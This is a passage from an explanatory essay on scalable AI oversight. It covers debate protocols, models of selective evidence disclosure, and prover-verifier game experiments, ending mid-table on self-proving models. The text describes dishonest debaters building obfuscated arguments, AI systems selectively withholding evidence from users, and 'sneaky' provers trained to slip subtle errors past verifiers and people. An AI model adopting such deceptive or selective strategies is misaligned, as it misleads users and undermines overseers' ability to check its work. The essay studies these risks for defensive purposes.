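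Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. Fast tests show that it is composite, but Alice can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob would have to make progress on factoring it to say which claim is wrong. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge why factors are so hard to find. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying that the judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

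If the judge rejected every long argument that might hide a flaw, a dishonest Bob could defeat a correct 100-step argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. This rule would preserve soundness but lose completeness. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent sure of something from long experience but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check.

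### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write everything down. It treats human judgment as an oracle. In the simplest version, both debaters follow an agreed procedure, such as asking of each passage in a contract whether it is fair. Alice records every step and every answer she expects a person to give. Bob goes through the same procedure and names a step she got wrong, such as the one bad passage in 10,000 that she marked as fair. The judge looks only at that step, which takes at most a fixed number of human judgments, however long the contract is.

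The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the procedure itself, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. This guarantee holds only if there is an argument short enough to write out in full, a person can judge each step of it, and the honest debater can predict those judgments accurately without asking anyone. The first condition excludes the enormous trees of possible arguments that made the PSPACE result impressive.

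People also disagree with one another, so a more realistic version has Alice state probabilities. When reviewing research on caffeine and learning, she might leave out a study and predict that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the proportion who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

This version works efficiently only if small errors in those probabilities don't add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*, defined so that changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it grows with the square of *K*. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it must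 detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's prediction. Constants in proofs are often much larger than practice requires, but *K* can be nearly 10,000 for a contract in which all 10,000 passages must be fair.

These ratings are for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people using the trained system trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects, without any human judgment.

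### Rewarding doubt

Requiring a complete written argument gives up much of the efficiency of the original debates, which examined only one branch. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to recover it by giving Bob an easier task. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses points if she is wrong. Along the way, she can also score by exposing inconsistencies between Bob's probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts.

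Bob can respond to the obfuscated 100-step argument by saying that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so the one she picks is almost certainly true. Bob's estimate for that step is only one percentage point off, and she gains almost nothing.

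But an honest Alice with 100 true steps does no better if Bob gives the same probabilities. The protocol therefore works only for true claims that Alice can defend with a *stable* argument. An argument is stable at level ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100, since a 1 percent chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false.

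By contrast, suppose that studies finding a drug effective outnumber the others two to one. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is about 4. To deny the majority, Bob must cast at least 25 percentage points of doubt on the average favourable study. Alice can pick a sound one and win by a wide margin.

Only completeness depends on stability. An honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average score low even when her argument is unstable, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in how the original proof of the main theorem defined stability. The corrected version is dated July 2026.

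The theorem is still far from a usable method. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. With 10 sub-claims this factor is about a billion, and with 99 it is too large for any computer to handle. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

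Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect real arguments to be stable where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science and law. That seems right when most of the evidence points the same way. Stability is much less likely for a mathematical proof, a contract, or a computer program that a single bug can break. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof assistants for the mathematical parts of a debate and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Many practical decisions fit neither category, because they rest on a chain of judgments that nobody can formalize and that all have to be right. Alice could sometimes find independent support for each judgment, but nobody has shown how often.

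### What a fragile argument costs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice lists her sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one at random for further debate, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument.

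If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two-thirds and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a lie. If she claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, one lie is enough to create a false majority, and his chance could be as low as 1 in 50. Bob can therefore object that the margin is too thin, and Alice loses even if exactly 50 papers do support her. This is a problem for close questions, which are often the ones people most want to settle.

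Each further level of debate divides the minimum chance of exposing a lie by ρ. With three levels and ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 items. The guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the 2025 theorem covers only the average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

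Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ consultations of human judgment, counting the debaters' own predictions of it. For the 100-step argument, that means roughly 100 consultations. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people's judgments relate to one another, so that the answer to one question helps locate mistakes elsewhere.

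### What the opponent contributes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that adding an opponent doesn't extend what a verifier can check in fully mathematical problems. An opponent does help when a task includes human judgments, because it can search thousands of them for a mistake, and the judge then has to examine only one.

In principle, a trusted program could do the searching. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can become a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees, because the verifier can follow the opponent's strategy itself. But the verifier would then have to predict human judgments as well as Bob does, and people would have to trust those predictions. In a debate, nobody has to trust Bob, because the judge checks the step he names.

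The drawback is that this approach relies on Bob to look for flaws. The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8051 is composite even if every other prover is lazy or dishonest. If Bob raises no objection to a contract, that is evidence the contract is sound only to the extent that he would have noticed and reported a real flaw. Chen and colleagues question whether developers can reliably give both debaters the right incentives. Using two copies of one model, as Irving and colleagues suggest, makes the debaters equally able, but both copies may also miss the same flaws.

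We can learn even less about the judge from the theorems. Irving and colleagues imagine debaters who disagree about a lemma on page 1,729 of a proof and narrow their dispute to one small inference full of terms the judge has never seen. They ask whether people could check such inferences reliably, and whether people would side with whatever they already believed. Barnes and Christiano ran debates about physics in which the honest side often needed the judge to be at least 99 percent confident about a final sub-claim. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

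*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate treat the human's answer as correct, or at least as correct on average over many raters, rather than treating the human as a checker who may make mistakes. A single decision at the end gives mistakes less chance to accumulate than 50 separate checks do, but the debaters choose which decision the judge has to make. A judge who is right about 99 percent of the passages in a 10,000-passage contract is wrong about 100 of them, and a dishonest debater who can predict the judge's answers needs to find only one. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any debate protocol can withstand errors of this kind.

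## Theory: how true and verified claims can still mislead

A proof checker or a debate judge decides whether a claim is true, but neither controls which claims come up. Someone who never says anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell, as the clever arguer did with the two boxes.

Selecting which reasons to give is harmless when those reasons settle the question by themselves. Showing that 83 × 97 = 8051 proves that 8051 isn't prime, whatever other facts are left out. Most decisions, though, rest on evidence that other facts could outweigh. A verified trial in which a drug worked is a good reason to prescribe it, but a much weaker one if the manufacturer also ran four trials in which it failed. Economists study this problem with models in which a speaker can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The speaker, who corresponds to the prover, wants the most favourable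 response possible, whatever the truth is.

### Why silence can force disclosure

In the simplest model, withholding evidence doesn't work. Suppose every furnace seller has a certificate with a test score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to show their certificates. The remaining sellers would have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to disclose, so buyers would know that any seller who kept quiet had a 1. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

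In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that buyers can infer a product's quality even when sellers make true but vague claims. If a seller says only that a product meets or exceeds some standard, the buyer should assume that it just meets it. Sellers can always reveal everything, so they will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full truth would. A rational buyer's opinions are correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument in 1981.

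This result is encouraging for a weak verifier because it needs only one speaker, who can be entirely selfish, but the listener has to know a good deal. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a single speaker may be enough if the listener reasons strategically and knows which variables matter and what the speaker wants. Milgrom's proof also assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

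### When the listener doesn't know what evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts they could release without hurting their firms' earnings. In the model now named after Dye, the listener can't tell whether a silent speaker is hiding bad news or has no news.

Suppose that furnace scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that only three-quarters of sellers have a certificate. Sellers with scores below 1/3 can now hide among those who have none. A quarter of all sellers have no certificate, and their furnaces average 1/2. Another quarter have a certificate with a score below 1/3, and theirs average 1/6. Buyers therefore expect 1/3 from a seller who shows no certificate, which is more than a seller with a lower score would get by showing one. This hurts the honest sellers who have no certificate, because buyers value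 their furnaces at 1/3 instead of 1/2. Some hiding continues even if 99 percent of sellers have certificates, though only for scores below 1/11.

In Dye's model, a seller who shows the certificate has nothing left to hide. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) points out that this no longer holds when a speaker may have many pieces of evidence. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies speakers with large datasets whose size the listener doesn't know. Suppose a good drug helps 60 percent of patients and a poor one helps 40 percent. A company tests a poor drug on 300 patients, and it helps 120 of them. If the company drops 100 of the failures, it can show 200 genuine records with a success rate of 60 percent, which is what an honest trial of a good drug on 200 patients would be expected to produce. A regulator who knew that the trial had 300 patients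 would ask about the other 100. Gao shows that speakers disclose all their data when the listener knows how much they have.

An AI system that knows far more than its user is usually closer to Gao's speaker than to Milgrom's seller. If a hospital asks such a system which of two drugs to buy, the system may have read thousands of studies and run its own analyses, and the hospital won't know how many. A log of its searches and analyses would help, but wouldn't include what it had learned in training. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) models a further difficulty, in which the speaker chooses a test in private and can't prove which one it was. The hospital may also not know which drug the system favours, so it can't tell which drug the missing evidence counts against. Unraveling is more plausible for narrow questions with a known list of evidence, such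 as whether a machine passed each of 12 required inspections.

A listener who can't force disclosure can still be skeptical. Rappoport (2025) proves in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* that the more evidence a listener expects a speaker to hold, the less favourably the listener should respond to any given message. The hospital should therefore give less weight to three favourable studies from an AI system that has read everything than to the same three from a doctor who has read only four. This disadvantages an honest system whose thorough search turned up only three studies, because its user can't distinguish it from one that is hiding others.

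### A few facts chosen from many

A listener who knows how much evidence exists can still be misled if they have time for only a little of it. Milgrom showed that a seller whose buyer can take in only a few facts will present the most favourable ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. In each round, an urn was red or yellow with equal probability. The letter A appeared on 45 percent of the balls in a red urn and 10 percent of those in a yellow one. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show one or three of them to another student, the receiver. Senders earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red, while receivers earned more for accuracy.

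If a sender who can show one ball always shows an A when there is one, its value as evidence depends on how many balls the sender had to choose from:

| Balls drawn | Chance of at least one A, red urn | Chance of at least one A, yellow urn | Confidence in red after seeing an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

The ball is real in every case, and inspecting it would not reveal the difference. With 50 draws, an A provides almost no evidence.

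The receivers only partly understood this. After seeing an A, their average confidence in red was 82 percent when the sender had one ball and 64 percent when the sender had 50. With 50 balls, the best response was somewhat above the 50 percent in the table, because some senders held back. When senders could show three balls out of 50, about 17 percent of them tended not to show their best balls if the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. Even allowing for this, receivers in the 50-ball versions made only about two-thirds of the correction they should have made.

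Giving the sender a moderate amount of choice can help the receiver. When the sender can show three balls, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.70 between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess if the sender has only three to choose from, and 0.85 if the sender has ten. The correlation is higher with ten because a sender who can't find three good balls among them probably has a yellow urn. With 50 balls, the predicted correlation falls to 0.24. Requiring senders with 50 balls to show all three would change little, because nearly all of them already do.

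### A listener who can check only one thing

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) examines how well a listener can decide with a single check. Suppose an employer wants to hire an applicant only if the applicant's scores in two previous jobs add up to at least 1. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The applicant knows both scores and wants the job regardless, but the employer can check only one.

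With no check, the employer is wrong half the time. If the employer always checks the first job and hires when the score is at least 1/2, the error falls to 1/4. The employer can do better by letting the applicant choose which score to show and requiring it to be at least some threshold *z* above 1/2.

To find the best threshold, picture all possible applicants as points in a square with sides of length 1. The employer makes two kinds of mistake:

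- **Rejecting a good applicant:** both scores are below *z*, but they add up to at least 1. These applicants form a triangle with two sides of length 2*z* − 1, so its area is (2*z* − 1)²/2.
- **Hiring a bad applicant:** one score is at least *z*, but the two add up to less than 1. These applicants form two triangles, each with two sides of length 1 − *z*, so their total area is (1 − *z*)².

Raising *z* increases the first area and reduces the second. The slope of their sum is 2(2*z* − 1) − 2(1 − *z*) = 6*z* − 4, which is zero at *z* = 2/3, where the sum is smallest. At that threshold, the employer wrongly rejects 1/18 of all applicants and wrongly hires 1/9, for a total error of 1/6. If the employer kept the threshold at 1/2, as if the score had been picked at random, the error would be 1/4, the same as always checking the first job. The applicant's choice therefore reduces the error only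 because the employer raises the threshold to account for it.

No other rule does better, even if it uses random checks. Suppose a good applicant scores 0.6 for both jobs, one bad applicant scores 0.6 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and another bad applicant has the reverse. Whichever score the employer checks, one of the bad applicants has the same score for that job. If the employer would accept the good applicant, that bad applicant could say the same thing and be accepted too. The chances of a mistake for these three must therefore add up to at least 1, an average of at least 1/3 each. Glazer and Rubinstein fill half of the square of possible scores with separate trios like this one, so the overall chance of a mistake is at least half of 1/3, or 1/6.

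The error of 1/6 is an average over all applicants. An applicant with scores of 0.9 and 0.05 gets the job every time, so the soundness error is 1 in the worst-case sense used for interactive proofs. Repeating the check doesn't help, because the 0.9 is genuine.

Random checks do help in some other problems. Suppose there are three jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the employer wants at least two to have gone well. The best fixed rule is wrong 1/4 of the time. If the applicant must name two good jobs and the employer checks one of them at random, the error rate falls to 3/16, because an applicant with only one good job has to lie about the other and gets caught half the time.

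### Rules that limit selection

One remedy is to set the question and the required evidence before the speaker knows what the evidence will show. If the receiver in the urn game asks in advance for the seventh ball drawn, an A again justifies 82 percent confidence, even if there are 50 balls. In research, a plan set in advance must cover more than the final report. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) describes work on three points at which a researcher can manipulate a trial: choosing the subjects, deciding who gets the treatment, and reporting the results.

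This remedy assumes that the listener knows what to ask for. A hospital that requires data on heart problems and strokes won't learn about liver damage if nobody thought to list it, even when the AI system has evidence of it. The hospital could ask the system to help write the list, but then the system would again influence which evidence is selected. Public decisions also raise the problem of who may choose the premises.

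The hospital could also require the same certificate for the options that the system rejects. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman's chart showing that one furnace has a lower lifetime cost. Every figure may be right, but the salesman could have chosen which rival models to include and how many years to count. If the buyer had the same figures for every furnace they were considering, they might find that several are equally cheap, so low cost would be no reason to prefer the salesman's.

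For this to work, the list must include the good options, and the speaker must search equally hard for evidence on each. Suppose two products are both as poor as the yellow urn. If the speaker draws 50 balls for its favourite and one for the rival, it can show an A for the favourite 99.5 percent of the time and for the rival 10 percent. The rule must therefore specify how the speaker searches, as well as the form of the certificate. Listeners also have to notice what the speaker leaves out. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* found that people did not become more skeptical about an undisclosed attribute when a sender who could have disclosed two attributes revealed only one.

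A third option is to let an opponent choose what the listener checks, as in AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts found that listeners can need less knowledge and sophistication when the parties informing them have strongly opposed interests. But an opponent also selects which evidence to show. In the job example, an opponent who knows both scores would always show the lower one. By symmetry, the employer's best rule is then to hire if that score is at least 1/3, and the employer still misjudges 1/6 of applicants. The employer now wrongly hires 1/18 of applicants and wrongly rejects 1/9, so the opponent helps if bad hires do more harm than wrong rejections.

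Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found a similar shift in a model of a trial. The opponent's questions sometimes expose a party who withheld evidence and sometimes make an honest party look deceitful. For any given evidence, these questions don't change the total chance of a wrong verdict, but they move some of the risk onto the party being questioned. That party then has less reason to look for evidence, so verdicts get worse overall. Letting the party's own lawyer ask further questions reduces errors for any given evidence, but the party still has less reason to look for it.

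Evidence from opposing advocates may also cancel out. In the urn game, D is as common in yellow urns as A is in red ones. If each advocate has 50 balls and can show one, the listener will see an A and a D about 99 percent of the time, whatever the urn's colour, and the opponent can't refute the A because it is real.

The listener can require a claim about all the evidence, such as how many of the 50 balls are As, which gives the opponent something to refute. A red urn yields about 22 As on average and a yellow one about 5. If the speaker inflates the number, an opponent who has seen every ball can point to a miscounted one, as in debate. This works when both sides have access to a fixed body of evidence, but not if the speaker drew another 50 balls in private and submitted the better set.

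## Experiments that train models to be checkable

In interactive proofs and debates, the verifier follows a procedure that someone has designed. Nobody has written such a procedure for judging solutions in ordinary English, even to school arithmetic problems, so some researchers have tried to train a verifier instead. They have a small model judge a larger model's solutions, and they reward the larger model partly for convincing the small one.

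### The first prover-verifier games

Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. One neural network, the prover, sends a message to another, the verifier, which then answers a yes-or-no question. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. Both gain from an honest message when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier. The verifier therefore has to learn which messages it can rely on.

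The result depends on which network commits to its strategy first. A prover that goes first does best by sending messages that carry no information. Suppose the right answer is yes half the time, and the prover's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gives to yes. With uninformative messages, the verifier always gives yes a probability of 0.5, and the average penalty is 0.69. If the messages reveal the truth, the verifier gives yes a probability near zero on half the questions, and the penalty on those is very large.

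A verifier that goes first can fix what it will accept, much as an examiner publishes a marking scheme. The prover then gains by supplying a real proof whenever one exists. The verifier must commit before it sees the question, because otherwise it could adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever happened to be right, and never learn to check anything. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play. Only the two in which the verifier commits first, without having seen the question, guarantee that every equilibrium is a complete and sound procedure. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy.)

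In one of the toy problems used to test the idea, the prover saw a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares that contained a plus sign, and the verifier had to name the plus sign's colour after looking at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send a location, and the verifier learned to look there. When the claim was false, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, but the verifier rejected the claim.

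A verifier can do well in training by recognising the prover's habits instead of checking its messages. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and then trained the prover further, or adjusted its messages directly, to find anything that would fool it. The verifier still rejected at least 99 percent of false claims. A verifier that had trained with a cooperative prover rejected none of them. (The paper gives these figures as precision in one place and specificity in another. Only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, fits with the perfect recall it also reports.)

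### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems with known answers.

The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

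In the game, one large model plays two roles. Its instructions tell it either to be helpful and solve the problem correctly, or to be sneaky and write a solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Training runs in rounds, each with two phases:

1. The small verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
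2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and adjusts towards those that earn more reward. The reward depends on its role, on whether its answer is correct, and on the verifier's score.

Both models restart from their original state in each round, so a later verifier differs from an earlier one only because it has trained on more kinds of deception. The two models train on separate halves of the problems.

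The most successful reward compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. A solution that scores at or below the average earns −1 whether or not it is correct.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

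This reward prioritizes being convincing over being correct. The helpful prover loses only 0.5 for an incorrect solution that scores 0.5 above average, which is less than the penalty for a correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Late in that training, a very small model could still tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Under the reward in the table, the small model did little better than chance by the last round.

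### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

The theory behind the game extends the result about the order of play. The verifier commits to a scoring rule, knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier fully accepts and no prover can get an incorrect solution accepted.

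In outline, the proof is that a verifier that scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect solution 0 makes no mistakes, so a verifier that moves first cannot do better. If some incorrect solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky prover would gain by switching to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium.

This argument requires a sneaky prover that can switch to any solution, so the theorem lets provers be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions. Real language models can represent only some of these mappings, and their outputs are partly random. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. The reward in the table doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions, that a prover always earns more for doing its assigned job than for failing at it.

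The experiments therefore test a much weaker form of soundness than the classical one, which covers every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues test whether the verifier withstands provers that are of the same kind as the helpful one and have had limited training. They trained new provers only to attack the verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round of the game, none of these attacks broke verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of its power took longer to break in later rounds, but two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

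### What people could check

The flaws that still fooled the verifier became harder to see. An early sneaky solution to a problem about lemonade sales speculated about the seller's family and never did the calculation. A later one answered a problem in which Tom and Jerry split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. Its only mistake was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led it to round up to four gallons instead of three and conclude that each of them owed $100 instead of $75.

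In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of whether a solution was correct. They had 45 seconds for each and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds of training, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover had also become substantially more accurate.

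*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) still cites this as evidence that training a model to convince a weaker verifier makes its reasoning easier for people to check. The evidence is good, but only for honest mistakes, because the incorrect solutions in that comparison came from a prover that was meant to produce correct ones.

The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had one minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions was fairly high but fell over the rounds. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could explain the fall, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. If the solutions did become harder to judge, flaws selected to fool a small model also fool people. That would make the small model a useful stand-in for a human checker, but the training would also have made the prover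 better at deceiving people.

### Why the size of the verifier matters

The training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. In one problem from that unstable run, a girl is 3 and the prover had to find the age of a man 15 times as old. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and gave a final answer of 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that such a small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, in which case the prover is rewarded for whatever text happens to score well.

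Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust from one round to the next. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure.

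Both failures matter as models grow more capable, because people's abilities stay the same and the gap will widen. Developers could train each model against a somewhat weaker one, but they would need separate evidence for each pair that solutions legible to the weaker model are also legible to people.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover ended up less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at about 60 percent and the other model's at about 80 percent.

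Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many mistakes people catch. Out of 100 problems, the legible model gets 40 wrong and the other model gets 20 wrong. If people catch half of the other model's mistakes, 10 get through. To let only 10 through with the legible model, they would have to catch three-quarters of its mistakes, and they would still end up with 60 correct answers instead of 80.

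The tax may also be larger than necessary, because Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to find its answer using reasoning that a weaker model could follow. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. They also worried that training a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, which is another reason to leave that reasoning alone.

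Kim and Lee tested this division of labour. They first trained a *solver* only to find correct answers. They then trained a *translator*, which reads the solver's working and writes a checkable solution with the same answer. In its sneaky role, the translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution with a different one.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases. Kim and Lee also trained a single model to do both jobs, using a method similar to Kirchner's, and it was right only 22.3 percent of the time.

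The split may not account for the whole difference, because the solver could reason at length before answering, while the single model had to write its final solution immediately. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax they measured. They also used small, older models. The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b, which got 9.6 percent of the problems right before training, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B.

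Kim and Lee observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the second verifier than the first. They didn't test the solutions on people, so the experiment shows that translation can preserve accuracy, but not how much easier it makes the solutions for people to check.

### Defending an answer that another model chose

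The translator starts with a conclusion and builds a case for it, so its solutions are rationalizations. As with the bribed prover and 8051, this does no harm if the check is sound. But the verifier here is a small language model that has learned to recognise errors from examples, so it may accept a solution that contains an error.

Suppose the solver is right 57 percent of the time and the verifier accepts 95 percent of correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 10 percent of incorrect solutions, about 93 percent of the solutions it accepts are correct. If a more skilful translator raises the share of incorrect solutions accepted to 60 percent, only about 68 percent of accepted solutions are correct, even though the solver is still right 57 percent of the time.

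In Kim and Lee's theoretical game, the translator has an incentive to become more skilful in this way. Its ordinary role rewards it for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, even when the answer is wrong. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in such cases the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to trick the verifier. This doesn't matter at a perfect equilibrium, where nothing can trick the verifier, but it could matter a great deal before the game reaches one.

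Kim and Lee used a different reward in practice. A faithful solution that scores above average receives its score if the solver is right and the negative of that score if the solver is wrong. A solution that scores at or below average receives −2 either way. Suppose the solver is wrong and four attempts at a translation score −1.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 1.3 relative to their average. Their rewards are −2, −2, −0.2 and −1.3. The reversal discourages the most persuasive defence of the wrong answer, but the least persuasive attempts still do worst, so the translator does best by being slightly more convincing than average.

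Outside training, the translator receives no information about whether the solver is right, so it can write a weaker argument for a wrong answer only if it has learned to detect the error itself.

### Training without an answer key

Both experiments rely heavily on known answers to teach the verifier which solutions are correct and to determine the prover's reward. Kim and Lee also use them to decide when to reverse the sign. If nobody knows the answer to a question, such as which of two untested policies would work better, a developer could still reward the translator for convincing the verifier, but that would amount to training it to argue cleverly for whatever the solver had concluded.

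Kirchner and colleagues discuss two ways to proceed. One is to train on many kinds of problem with known answers and hope that legibility carries over to problems without them. Their experiment used only one fairly easy set of problems with standard solutions, so it provides no evidence about whether this happens. The other is to replace the answer key with a signal such as whether the model reaches the same answer repeatedly, but a model that always makes the same mistake would pass that test.

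The lack of an answer key also makes it hard to measure how often a verifier accepts wrong answers. Developers could measure this on old questions whose answers have since become known, but the error rate might differ for new ones.

### Models that answer to a fixed verifier

A learned verifier can be fooled by text unlike anything it has seen, but "a proof checker cannot be flattered" (*Proof-Carrying Cognition*). In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) keep the verifier fixed and train only the prover. A person writes the verifier for a particular task and proves it sound on every input, even against provers with unlimited computing power. The model may still fail to prove some answers, but the verifier will catch its mistakes.

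The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks that equation and that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model output 3 instead, the proof would need whole numbers *a* and *b* with 30*a* + 42*b* = 3, and none exist because the left side is always a multiple of 6. The same reasoning applies to any pair of numbers, so the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, which means the soundness error is zero.

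Amit and colleagues trained a small model of 6.3 million parameters in several ways. The simplest was to have it imitate correct answers with valid proofs. It could then improve by reinforcement learning, writing its own proofs and learning from those the verifier accepted. Reinforcement learning was slow, and it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The most effective method was imitation of examples that included some intermediate steps of the calculation.

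| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
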